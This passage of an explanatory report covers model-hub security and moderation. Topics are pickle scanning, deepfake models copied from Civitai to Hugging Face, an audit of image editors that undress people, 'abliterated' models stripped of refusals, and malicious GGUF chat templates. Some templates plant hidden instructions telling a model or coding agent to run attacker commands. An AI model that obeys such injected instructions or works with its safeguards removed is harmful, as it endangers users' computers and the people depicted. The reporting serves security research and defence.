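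The safetensors file had passed both a pickle scan and a virus scan. The pickle scan returned the message "No Pickle imports", which is true of every genuine safetensors file. A pass therefore confirms that a safetensors file contains no pickle, whereas for a pickled file it means that the scanner detected nothing it classes as dangerous.

Civitai also made pickles easier to avoid without banning them. Users with an account could set a preferred format, and according to Civitai's older reference for programmers, the site used this preference to choose which of a model's files to offer first. This only helped if the uploader had supplied both formats.

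### Why hobbyists switched to safetensors

Antivirus alerts gave some model makers a reason to switch to safetensors. In *Report*, the user yonosoy told the makers of one image model that Microsoft Defender had found the Windows trojan Sirefef in their file. The user thought it might be a false alarm, but Hugging Face's pickle scanner had failed with an error and couldn't confirm that. The makers published a safetensors version in early January 2023. Another user, halr9000, in *Report*, was sure that an alert about a different model was false, but called it "annoying and preventable with safetensors".

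The new format was also faster, which mattered to people who switched models many times in an evening. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives timings for Stable Diffusion 2.1, measured on one AMD processor:

| What was loaded | Safetensors | Pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model needs | 2.03 seconds | 2.66 seconds |
| 500 MB of weights alone | 3.5 milliseconds | 172.8 milliseconds |

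Reading the weights was about 50 times faster, but it was a small part of the work, so the user saved only about a quarter of the total time.

Switching to safetensors also depended on people's image-generation programs. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists Civitai and AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, a widely used program for running Stable Diffusion at home, among the projects that use the format. Because Civitai and the web UI both supported it, an uploader could publish a safetensors file and expect that most people could open it.

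### What happens to an upload today

Civitai's current developer documentation describes three operations on model files. *ModelClamScan* runs ClamAV, the antivirus engine that Hugging Face also uses. *ModelHash* computes several kinds of hash, and *ModelParseMetadata* reads the header of a safetensors file. Each file's public record shows the results of the virus scan and of a separate pickle scan.

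Civitai reports the result of either scan as "Pending", "Success", "Danger" or "Error". The last three match PickleScan's outcomes (no malware, malware and a failed scan), which its developers modelled on ClamAV's. This is consistent with Civitai using PickleScan for its pickle scans, but many scanners could report the same three outcomes.

These descriptions are a guide for programmers and don't set policy. According to Civitai's *API Reference*, the pages on individual operations are generated automatically from a technical specification. These pages describe what the ClamAV step does when a program requests it, but not whether every upload must pass it before anyone can download the file. The definitions of the four results don't settle this either. A file marked "Pending" may be unavailable until the scan finishes, or available with a warning.

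The rules for withdrawn models are clearer. When moderators archive a model, Civitai's public interface stops listing its files and download link, according to Civitai's *Model versions*. If they take the model down, its preview images disappear as well. Moderators can withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to malware, such as Civitai's later ban on models of real people, and the documentation doesn't connect either action to a failed scan.

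A "Success" result on a pickled file also doesn't guarantee that the file is safe. Trail of Bits, a security company that makes its own pickle scanner, uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there didn't detect it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) concludes that attackers can still easily get around existing tools. The test didn't involve Civitai, but Civitai may use one of the same scanners.

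### How many pickled files remain

The number of pickled files still on Civitai is unknown. Civitai labels each file's format, but its *Models* shows that outsiders can filter the catalogue by model type and base model, not by file format. To count the pickled files, a researcher would have to download the whole catalogue's records, at most 100 models at a time, and count the "PickleTensor" labels.

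Even that count could be too low. Civitai omits mature content unless the researcher asks for it, and in some regions omits it regardless, so researchers in different countries could get different totals. Uploaders can also keep individual files private, and some pickles may be inside archives labelled "Other".

The documentation's example is a recent safetensors checkpoint, WAI-illustrious-SDXL, with about 1.27 million downloads across all its versions. Its popularity illustrates why a count of files would be a poor measure of exposure, although one model can't represent the whole catalogue. A thousand rarely downloaded .ckpt files from 2022 may endanger fewer people than one pickled file that is popular today, so a useful count would also include recent downloads.

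### Reports of malware

The clearest report of malware on Civitai is an unconfirmed antivirus alert. In *Converting the ckpt files into safetensor is a good idea*, GoddessFreya13 described downloading a .ckpt file from Civitai and getting a Windows Defender warning. The user then tried the copy on Hugging Face, hoping it would be clean, but got the same warning. Defender labeled the trojan Sirefef, the same name as in the other complaint about an image model.

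This was probably a false alarm. Antivirus programs search for short patterns of bytes, and a file with billions of bytes of weights can contain such a pattern by chance. That would explain why the same supposed trojan appeared in two apparently unrelated models, although it could also have come from an infected file that both makers had used. Downloading the file again added little evidence, because a second copy should trigger the same alert whether or not the file is malicious.

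TechTactician's *Ckpt vs. Safetensors In Stable Diffusion*, an enthusiast's guide, mentions some recorded cases of malicious .ckpt files but no major incident. It isn't a systematic survey and doesn't link those cases to Civitai.

The researchers who have searched for malicious models haven't searched Civitai. Siddiq and colleagues didn't include it among the five hubs they studied, and Digregorio and colleagues also left it out. The malware searches by Zhao and colleagues and by Casey and colleagues covered only Hugging Face. The fact that these studies report no attacks on Civitai is therefore not evidence that none occurred.

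Victims may not report malicious checkpoints, because someone whose passwords are stolen weeks after trying 20 checkpoints has little reason to suspect one of them. Attacks through Civitai's weights are probably less common than in 2022, since safetensors files can't carry the usual kind of attack. The lack of confirmed cases is little further evidence of a decline.

### Protection on the user's own computer

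People who still had .ckpt files could scan them on their own computers before opening them. PickleScan checks a single file, a whole folder or a file at a web address, and looks inside PyTorch archives. It runs from the command line, which puts off many people who only want to make pictures. *Stable Diffusion Pickle Scanner GUI* adds a graphical interface to the same scanner, and its instructions use the checkpoint folder of a popular image program as an example.

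Converting a checkpoint to safetensors gives longer-lasting protection, but someone has to open the pickle first. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* recommends an online service that opens the pickled file on Hugging Face's machines, converts it and offers the new file to the model's owner. If the pickle contains an attack, Hugging Face's computers are exposed instead of the user's. Hobbyists could also convert files at home with the *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI* on GitHub. If a home converter opened a malicious pickle without restrictions, the attack would run on the user's computer.

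Some programs also checked files as they loaded them. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, uses the safetensors copy of a model by default if all the weights are available in that format. Its documentation also gives "really paranoid" users a few lines of code that disable PyTorch's ordinary loading function, so any attempt to open a pickle with it stops with an error. Image programs built on PyTorch can also use its restricted loading mode.

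Such checks sometimes confused people. In the discussion about the model that Defender had flagged, one user switched to the safetensors version and still got the message "Error verifying pickled file". The program had evidently tried to read something as a pickle, perhaps because it was too old to recognise the new format or was also loading a separate, pickled file. Users who see such an error on a supposedly safe file may be tempted to turn the check off.

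Civitai also helps protect people who got a file somewhere else. They can compute the file's hash and look it up on Civitai, which returns the matching model and its scan results. The AutoV2 hash shown on model pages is the first ten characters of the file's SHA-256 hash, a standard type that most computers can calculate. A program can look up 100 files at once.

The lookup works only for exact copies. Conversion changes the hash, and in the Safe and Stable tool's example, a checkpoint converted to safetensors and back no longer matches the original. A more serious gap is that the lookup returns "not found" for files Civitai has unpublished, just as it does for files that were never on the site. Someone who downloaded a malicious checkpoint before Civitai unpublished it would get no warning from the lookup.

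### Arc en Ciel's stricter rule

Arc en Ciel, a much smaller hub for image models, publicly answers the question that Civitai's documentation leaves open. Its *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated on 5 October 2026, states that users can download a file in the normal way only if its status is "CLEAN". Files that are waiting for a scan or whose scan failed stay blocked.

| Result of the scan | Hugging Face | Civitai | Arc en Ciel |
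|---|---|---|---|
| Not finished | No badge | "Pending"; effect on downloads not specified | Blocked |
| Failed | No badge | "Error"; effect on downloads not specified | Blocked |
| Problem found | Warning; no automatic block documented | "Danger"; effect on downloads not specified | Blocked |

The process depends on the format:

1. Arc en Ciel computes a SHA-256 hash for each file on its servers and checks that the file's structure matches its format.
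2. If the file could contain a pickle, Arc en Ciel also scans it with ClamAV and tries to open it with a restricted PyTorch loader.
3. A pickled file that passes both tests still isn't available for normal download. It stays blocked until an isolated review.

The last rule protects users even when a scanner misses an attack.

Arc en Ciel counted 16,064 downloadable entries, all marked "CLEAN". Of these, 15,976 were safetensors files and 14 were ONNX files. None had a .ckpt, .pt or .pth extension. The breakdown by format omits the remaining 74, which may not be weights.

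These figures come from Arc en Ciel itself, which describes them as a snapshot and not an outside audit. The hub counts all 16,064 entries as clean, but it lists one as held only on another website, and its own rules require it to block such entries as unverified. That could easily be an error in the records. The hub also reports no blocked files, so the figures give no example of the rule being applied.

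Still, Arc en Ciel, a small hub, has a stricter written policy on file formats than Hugging Face, which has far more money and several outside scanners. Being small and specialised may have made a strict policy easier to adopt. Image hobbyists had largely accepted safetensors, so Arc en Ciel could refuse pickles and lose few models. Hugging Face serves many more fields, and the same rule there would block the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories.

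## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people and their return on Hugging Face

A safetensors file can pass every malware scan and still contain a model that reproduces a particular woman's likeness without her consent. Civitai was scanning files by early 2023, but it let users publish models of real people until May 2025, when it banned them. Users then uploaded thousands of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

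### Deepfake models before the ban

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models for making deepfake images on Civitai and Hugging Face. The count started with every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. An initial check showed that almost all of these models were for photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. At the end of 2024 these models numbered 34,439 and had 14.9 million downloads in total. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters.

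Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. A few accounts published a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts, half had published only one model, while one had published 975.

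For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The researchers suspect that uploaders avoided explicit words to stay within Civitai's rules. If so, the tags understate how many models were for pornography.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using a different label. They collected the records of 221,304 Civitai adapters in January 2025 and found that 33,804 (15.3%) had a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. Both studies relied on labels in Civitai's records, so they would have missed models that uploaders had disguised.

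Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people the models depicted. They extracted names from the file names and asked three language models who each person was. They kept a result only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and pornographic performers came second among women. The method can recognise only people with a public record, so it leaves out private individuals.

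Hugging Face has no equivalent of the "Celebrity" tag, so Hawkins and colleagues used a smaller sample to compare the two hubs. They searched both hubs for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, discarded rarely used ones and labelled the rest by hand. Flux is a family of image generators that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The table combines the results for Stable Diffusion and Flux.

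| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Openly sexual | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |

Openly sexual models were about equally common on the two hubs, but models of real people were almost five times as common on Civitai. Part of that gap comes from sampling, because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA adapters, the usual form for deepfake models.

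Hugging Face was already a substantial source of deepfake models, though. Its 186 Flux models of real people had about 76,000 downloads a month. Civitai's 1,085 averaged roughly 144,000 a month, based on about 722,000 downloads in the five months or so since Flux came out. The hubs may count downloads differently, so this comparison is approximate.

### How Civitai came to ban the models

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but allowed models that could make them, which Hawkins and colleagues call a loophole. An uploader could keep a model online by using innocent pictures on its page, and Civitai had no control over what people made after downloading it. People could ask Civitai to remove models of themselves, but only if they knew the models existed.

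Civitai enforced its rules on children more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. The researchers take this as a sign that proactive moderation can work. But they judged models by their names, tags and descriptions, while Wagner and Cetinic looked inside the files. Among popular models with readable training captions, about 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Many such tags come from a website for anime pictures, so this doesn't contradict the finding about photorealistic models, but it does show that a model's page may reveal little about its training.

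In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban all models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that payment processors, which handle a website's card payments, had been pushing Civitai to change its policies, and that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that the announcement presented the ban mainly as legal compliance and said little about ethics.

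According to Hawkins and colleagues, users had tipped the creators of deepfake models only about $1,500 in total, in Civitai's virtual currency. But a payment processor can threaten all of a site's card income, so it has far more influence over the site than a depicted person who complains.

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Earlier counts make that number plausible. Users were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month at the end of 2024, and at that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by the end of May 2025.

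### Copies with generic names

Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it removed the models. The notice was fair to people about to lose their work, but it also gave others time to copy the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, published in July 2025, users had started organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first signalled that payment processors were forcing it to change its policies. They sped up after the announcement, and some shared software that could copy models to Hugging Face in batches.

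The copies on Hugging Face had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages did not identify the people depicted, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People found the copies through a separate website, where the volunteers listed each model's original name next to a link to the copy.

404 Media's reporter used that website to look for the deleted models, working from a spreadsheet in which Wagner and Cetinic had listed each model's name, old Civitai address and SHA-256 hash. The reporter found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The vast majority of the models depicted female celebrities. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media points out that people might want those for satire.

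Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from later that month, reports that a handful of accounts had uploaded much of the material. Banning those accounts would have been a quick way to slow the copying. One of the most active uploaders mentioned the copying project in their Hugging Face profile.

### What the 10% estimate leaves out

If Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, 404 Media found at most about 10% of them within two months. Wagner and Cetinic's figure of roughly 5,000 comes from 404 Media, not from a separate count.

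The true number of surviving copies is probably higher. The volunteers' website could list only copies they knew about, so the count would miss models uploaded independently, kept in a private repository or put on another hub. The Discord channel had hundreds of members who were still finding and uploading models when 404 Media published its article. Civitai also couldn't delete files people had saved on their own computers.

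A tenth of the models may also cover much more than a tenth of the people, because many celebrities had several models each. Someone who wants pictures of a particular actress needs only one that works. Neither 404 Media nor Wagner and Cetinic report how many different people the copies on Hugging Face depict.

However, the ban may not explain every copy. Transformer found one sexual deepfake model that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by July, so its uploader must have published it before the ban. 404 Media's count is less affected by this problem because the reporter started from a list of models that Civitai had deleted. But some of those models may already have been on both hubs before the ban, and counting them would require their upload dates.

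The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much people use them, and 404 Media gives no download figures for the copies on Hugging Face. Civitai users could browse by tag, see sample pictures and consult a leaderboard of "celebrity" creators, but to find the copies on Hugging Face they first had to know about the separate website. Many casual users probably didn't, so downloads may have fallen much more than the number of available models. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of such pornography, at least for a time.

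Download counts are an imperfect measure of harm because one person can make any number of pictures with one file. A user who can't find a copy of a model can also train a replacement. Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Users may therefore still have been able to recreate the roughly 90% of models that 404 Media didn't find.

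### Why the file scanners didn't stop the copies

Hugging Face, which received the copies, had the most documented file scanning of the hubs. Its scanners protect only people who download files, so one of these adapters could be correctly labeled "Safe" even though the scan does nothing to protect the woman whose likeness it reproduces.

The people who copied the models therefore had no reason to avoid a hub with good malware scanning. They probably wanted free storage on a hub that would not closely check what the models depicted.

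Hugging Face could have caught many of the copies by comparing every upload with a list of hashes like the one in Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet and sending matches to a moderator. This would have worked whatever the files were named. Uploaders could have evaded the check by altering the files, but the volunteers' website also used hashes to identify models, so altered files would have been harder for other users to find.

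Such a check requires one hub to share its list of deleted models with others. Civitai's public hash lookup can't be used for this because it leaves out withdrawn models.

The model files may also contain clues that their pages leave out. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most popular models on Civitai and identified the captioning software used for about 11,000 of them from training information in the files. A hub could search this information for names or sexual terms, even in a repository called "Test model". The search would miss any file without readable captions, which could be most of them, judging by these figures.

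### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy centres on consent. The May 2026 wording, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. It also requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk that others will misuse their work. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions by email.

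Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that its emphasis on consent covers both what users see and how people's identities are represented. The company argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that models are especially hard to moderate because the range of things they can produce keeps growing.

Accounts differ on whether Hugging Face's policy allows models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that every such model they found on Hugging Face probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade these models. Hugging Face may have changed the wording between the two reviews, or the reviewers may disagree about whether the rule covers models as well as pictures.

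The uncertainty makes Hugging Face's policy harder to enforce than Civitai's ban. Civitai's moderators only have to establish that a model depicts a real person, while Hugging Face's may also have to judge whether it is for making sexual images and whether the person agreed.

Hugging Face relied heavily on other people to find violations. It did not answer 404 Media's questions about the 5,000 copies. A week later, its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke the rules. She asked people to report such content but did not explain why Hugging Face had not acted on 404 Media's article.

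Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them and had not banned the most active uploaders. One model still online was a video model of an actress whose description referred to a film from when she was 15.

Relying on reports works badly when uploaders disguise their models. A woman who searches Hugging Face for her name won't find a model of herself called "LORA", so she can't report it. Journalists found these models only because they knew about the volunteers' website.

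### The AI Forensics audit

A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined a more direct way to make fake nude images on Hugging Face. The hub hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, small applications that run in a web browser, and some of them edit photographs. To use one of these, a user needs only one picture of a person and a written instruction, with no adapter, training or powerful computer.

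Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, ran three tests:

1. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks, such as image editing. A language model read the source code of those that produce images or videos and looked for any filter on what went in or came out.
2. They identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave nine of these models an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless.
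3. They published image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded the requests for a week. These Spaces never produced a picture, and users saw an error message instead.

In the code review, only 3% of the Spaces filtered their output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had a filter. Most of these used a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. It examines each finished picture, and the Space returns an error if the picture is sexually explicit.

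Seven of the nine image models complied with the request without the researchers trying to trick them. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate how many image editors on the hub would comply, but the sample covers the ones that users were most likely to see first.

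The researchers' own Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise were women. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, whereas most of the models on Civitai had a famous person's name. A rule against models of named people does little to protect a private individual when an image editor can undress anyone from a single photograph.

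Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the figure may be too high for image-editing Spaces in general, because users who got an error may have reworded their requests and tried again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing about the users, so they can't say how many people made the 1,081 requests. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its work by hand. They also couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people.

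Refusals by other AI services may also have raised the sexual share. People can use ChatGPT to remove the background from a holiday photograph, but those whose requests it refuses have to look for another tool. If this happens often, Hugging Face attracts users from stricter AI services as well as models from stricter hubs. The audit did not include a survey of users' reasons for coming, so it can't confirm this.

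### The response to the audit

The audit appeared on 28 July 2026. WIRED reported that day that Hugging Face had not answered many of its questions about moderation. Some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company, but WIRED could not tell whether its questions were the reason. Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on the hub. Their sample pictures were suggestive but not explicit, and Shultz thought the uploaders were trying to avoid moderators' attention.

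On 30 July, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the committee's ranking member, sent the congressional letter to Hugging Face's chief executive. Hassan cites WIRED's article for two statements by the company, so Hugging Face had presumably replied to the magazine by then. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

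Paul Bouchaud disagreed and told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs. The difficulty probably depends on the type of filter. Each Space runs code that its author wrote, so a single filter for all Spaces would have to work with many different designs. Hugging Face could more easily test a Space from outside, as an ordinary user would.

AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, and it found Spaces that could, according to the August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). This suggests that Hugging Face could find the riskiest Spaces without waiting for complaints, though it doesn't refute the company's statement, because testing an application differs from filtering every request. Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests, since an author can replace the model behind a Space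 at any time.

Hassan asked what review a Space had to pass before publication, how many Spaces Hugging Face had removed, and whether the company had ever tried to filter requests or outputs. Hassan also asked how someone could report a tool that had produced fake nude images of them. Answers were due by 20 August, and no reply appears to be public.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police service for reporting illegal online content, Pharos, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

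In June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to an EU ban on "nudification" tools, which was due to apply from 2 December. According to Euronews (2026), developers and app stores had until that month to remove such services, and providers must also assess any "foreseeable misuse" of their technology before releasing it.

Stan argues that the ban could miss its target, because the tools on Hugging Face do not need to be apps. But Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban also covers AI systems without reasonable safeguards, even if their makers didn't design them for this purpose. If so, it could apply to an ordinary image editor that undresses people on request. It is less clear who would be responsible for such an editor on Hugging Face, since one person may have made the model, another may have written the Space, and Hugging Face runs both on its computers.

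### Models stripped of safeguards

Hugging Face has a similar problem with language models. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this training. Researchers found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Disabling that part, a technique called "abliteration", makes the model much more likely to answer such requests.

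Stokel-Walker reports that about 6,500 models had tags such as "abliterated" in July 2026, which was about 0.2% of the 2.9 million on the hub. The tagged models include versions of very capable models. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

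Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" makes this rule difficult to apply to models whose refusals have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into an "answering machine". A security tester may need a model that will discuss attacks, and a novelist may want one that will write violent scenes, but neither model is designed for crime.

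Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering such models to everyone without restriction. A ready-made model saves its user that work, and a hub's search page makes it easy to find.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The same creator's other abliterated models stayed online. They included another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download only after accepting conditions and which the creator claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other accounts also stayed online, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

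Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have received a complaint about that model alone, or it may have acted on the model's name, which referred to a purpose that the policy forbids. If the name was the reason, the creator could avoid another removal by choosing a vaguer name, as the people who copied Civitai's models had done.

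## Malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face in November 2026 and the copy on Ollama

Attackers can also exploit the demand for models that don't refuse requests. In late November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, all advertised as "uncensored" or something similar. Two accounts had published them, and the models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face disabled all five soon after Düzgün published the findings, but an identical copy of one was still available on Ollama on 29 November.

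### A trojan inside two models

An account called Mir2k published two language models with their refusals removed. Each file contained a Windows trojan after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that GGUF software ignores. The models answered questions normally, and loading them did not start the trojan.

The files had ordinary chat templates when they went online on 22 and 24 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The new templates added an instruction, hidden from the user, that made the model begin every reply with a command. Anyone who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the trojan.

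Because of the delay, a cautious user who read the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong, and many early downloads probably contained the trojan without the trigger. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) gives 1,502 downloads for all five models at the time of the 26 November scan. The other account's three models had 482 downloads a day later, so Mir2k's two must have had at least 1,020 at the time of the scan.

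Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the trojan could steal passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, though not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It could also target two cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

Mir2k had also created 12 repositories named after models that people expected companies to release, such as Qwen4-27B. The repositories were empty, so scanners had nothing to inspect. The attacker may have planned to fill them on release day, when many people search for a new model and few know which account is official.

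### Hidden instructions for coding agents

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November, aimed at people who work in security. These files contained no trojan. If the user's message included a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to the conversation. The instruction was for a coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands on the user's computer, to download and run a script.

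This attack could work without a person copying anything, as long as the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the script was on a WordPress site the attacker had compromised. Düzgün could not recover it, so its effects are unknown.

Security researchers had known about this method for 16 months. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described malicious instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and a later study that Düzgün cites tested the attack on 18 models. Düzgün's contribution was to find real attackers using it. One of them, Mir2k, combined it with a program inside the model file.

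### Why scanners for pickle files missed these models

Faisal and ThreatRoundup report that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five models while they were online. Neither gives separate results for Hugging Face's scanners, so it is unclear whether visitors saw "ok" badges or no badges. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes earlier research in which poisoned GGUF files also passed all of Hugging Face's standard checks.

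A GGUF file contains no pickle, so a pickle scanner correctly finds nothing in it. Much of the scanning that Hugging Face has added since 2025 also focuses on pickle. Cisco's detection for model files covers common pickle-based formats. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced at the time that it was adding specialised model tools, including PickleScan and ModelScan.

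Some scanners read chat templates, but many look for an older attack. JFrog describes this attack, in which a template could run Python code on the user's machine through versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Such a template has to contain suspicious code, which a scanner can search for. The November templates contained ordinary conditions and sentences addressed to the model. A scanner could recognise the attack only by judging what those sentences were meant to make the model do.

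People can easily overlook the template because it seems like a setting. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) points out that a user who has scanned the weights may believe they have checked the whole model.

Antivirus software had a better chance of catching Mir2k's files because they contained a Windows program, but the attacker had disguised that program with filler in one file and compression in the other. File size may also have prevented detection. Cornelißen reports that Hugging Face checks only files under 2 GB, although Hugging Face's documentation from July 2026 describes a scan of every file and gives no limit. In a forum thread titled *ClamAV*, a user had asked how Hugging Face scanned larger models, because ClamAV can't handle files over 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. If the limit applies, ClamAV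 probably never examined that file.

Hugging Face could have caught both of Mir2k's models by applying safetensors' exact-fit rule to GGUF, which would reject any file with data left over after the weights. Düzgün recommends this check for hubs and for the programs that run models. It would have exposed the first trojan on 22 November, four days before the attacker added the trigger.

It would not have caught timdedid's models, which had nothing after the weights. For those, a hub could compare each template with the original model's and have a person review the differences. That would take more work, because publishers also change templates for good reasons, such as fixing errors.

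### What the scan could and could not detect

Of the about 3.27 million public repositories that Düzgün scanned, 226,310 had GGUF files. Those files held 2.56 petabytes of weights, too much to download conveniently, so Düzgün fetched only the beginning and end of each file. That was enough to extract 572,184 chat templates and look for data after the weights. The software analysed the templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious repositories by hand and removed security tests and research samples, which left the five.

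The method has several blind spots:

- It could not see inside the weights. In 2021, the researchers behind EvilModel hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, and Düzgün showed in the lab that an attacker could also use blocks of weights that the model multiplies by zero.
- It recorded a single day. On 25 November Mir2k's templates were still clean, and another attacker could have switched a template after the scan.
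- It looked for attacks through GGUF files. A repository with a malicious Python script or pickle could pass, so five is not the total number of malicious models on the hub.

Another 2026 audit, which used the chat template analysis tool *Canary*, found 24 dangerous templates in 185,000 GGUF models, a higher count than Düzgün's from fewer models. Twenty contained code that would run in a vulnerable program. The other four ran no code but manipulated the model's replies. One of them, for example, inserted a link and instructed the model not to say why. Its repository had "test" in its name, so Düzgün might have excluded it as an experiment. The two counts therefore don't show whether attacks became more or less common.

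Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infections is unknown. *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, makes the same point. Many people who downloaded a model may never have run the command or connected the model to an agent.

### From upload to removal

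| Date in November | Event | Downloads of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid publishes three models | |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with the trojan | |
| 26 | Mir2k adds the trigger; Düzgün scans the hub | 1,502 |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings; all five are still online | 2,428 |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five | 2,807 |
| 29 | Cornelißen confirms this through Hugging Face's programming interface | |

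Downloads rose by 926 between the scan and Düzgün's count on 27 November, mostly for Mir2k's models, and by another 379 before the final count. Some of the later downloads may have come from security researchers studying the files.

Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, according to Faisal. It acted within about a day of publication, when the models had been online for up to a week. Its response time is unknown because nobody has reported when it first learned of the models.

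### The copy on Ollama

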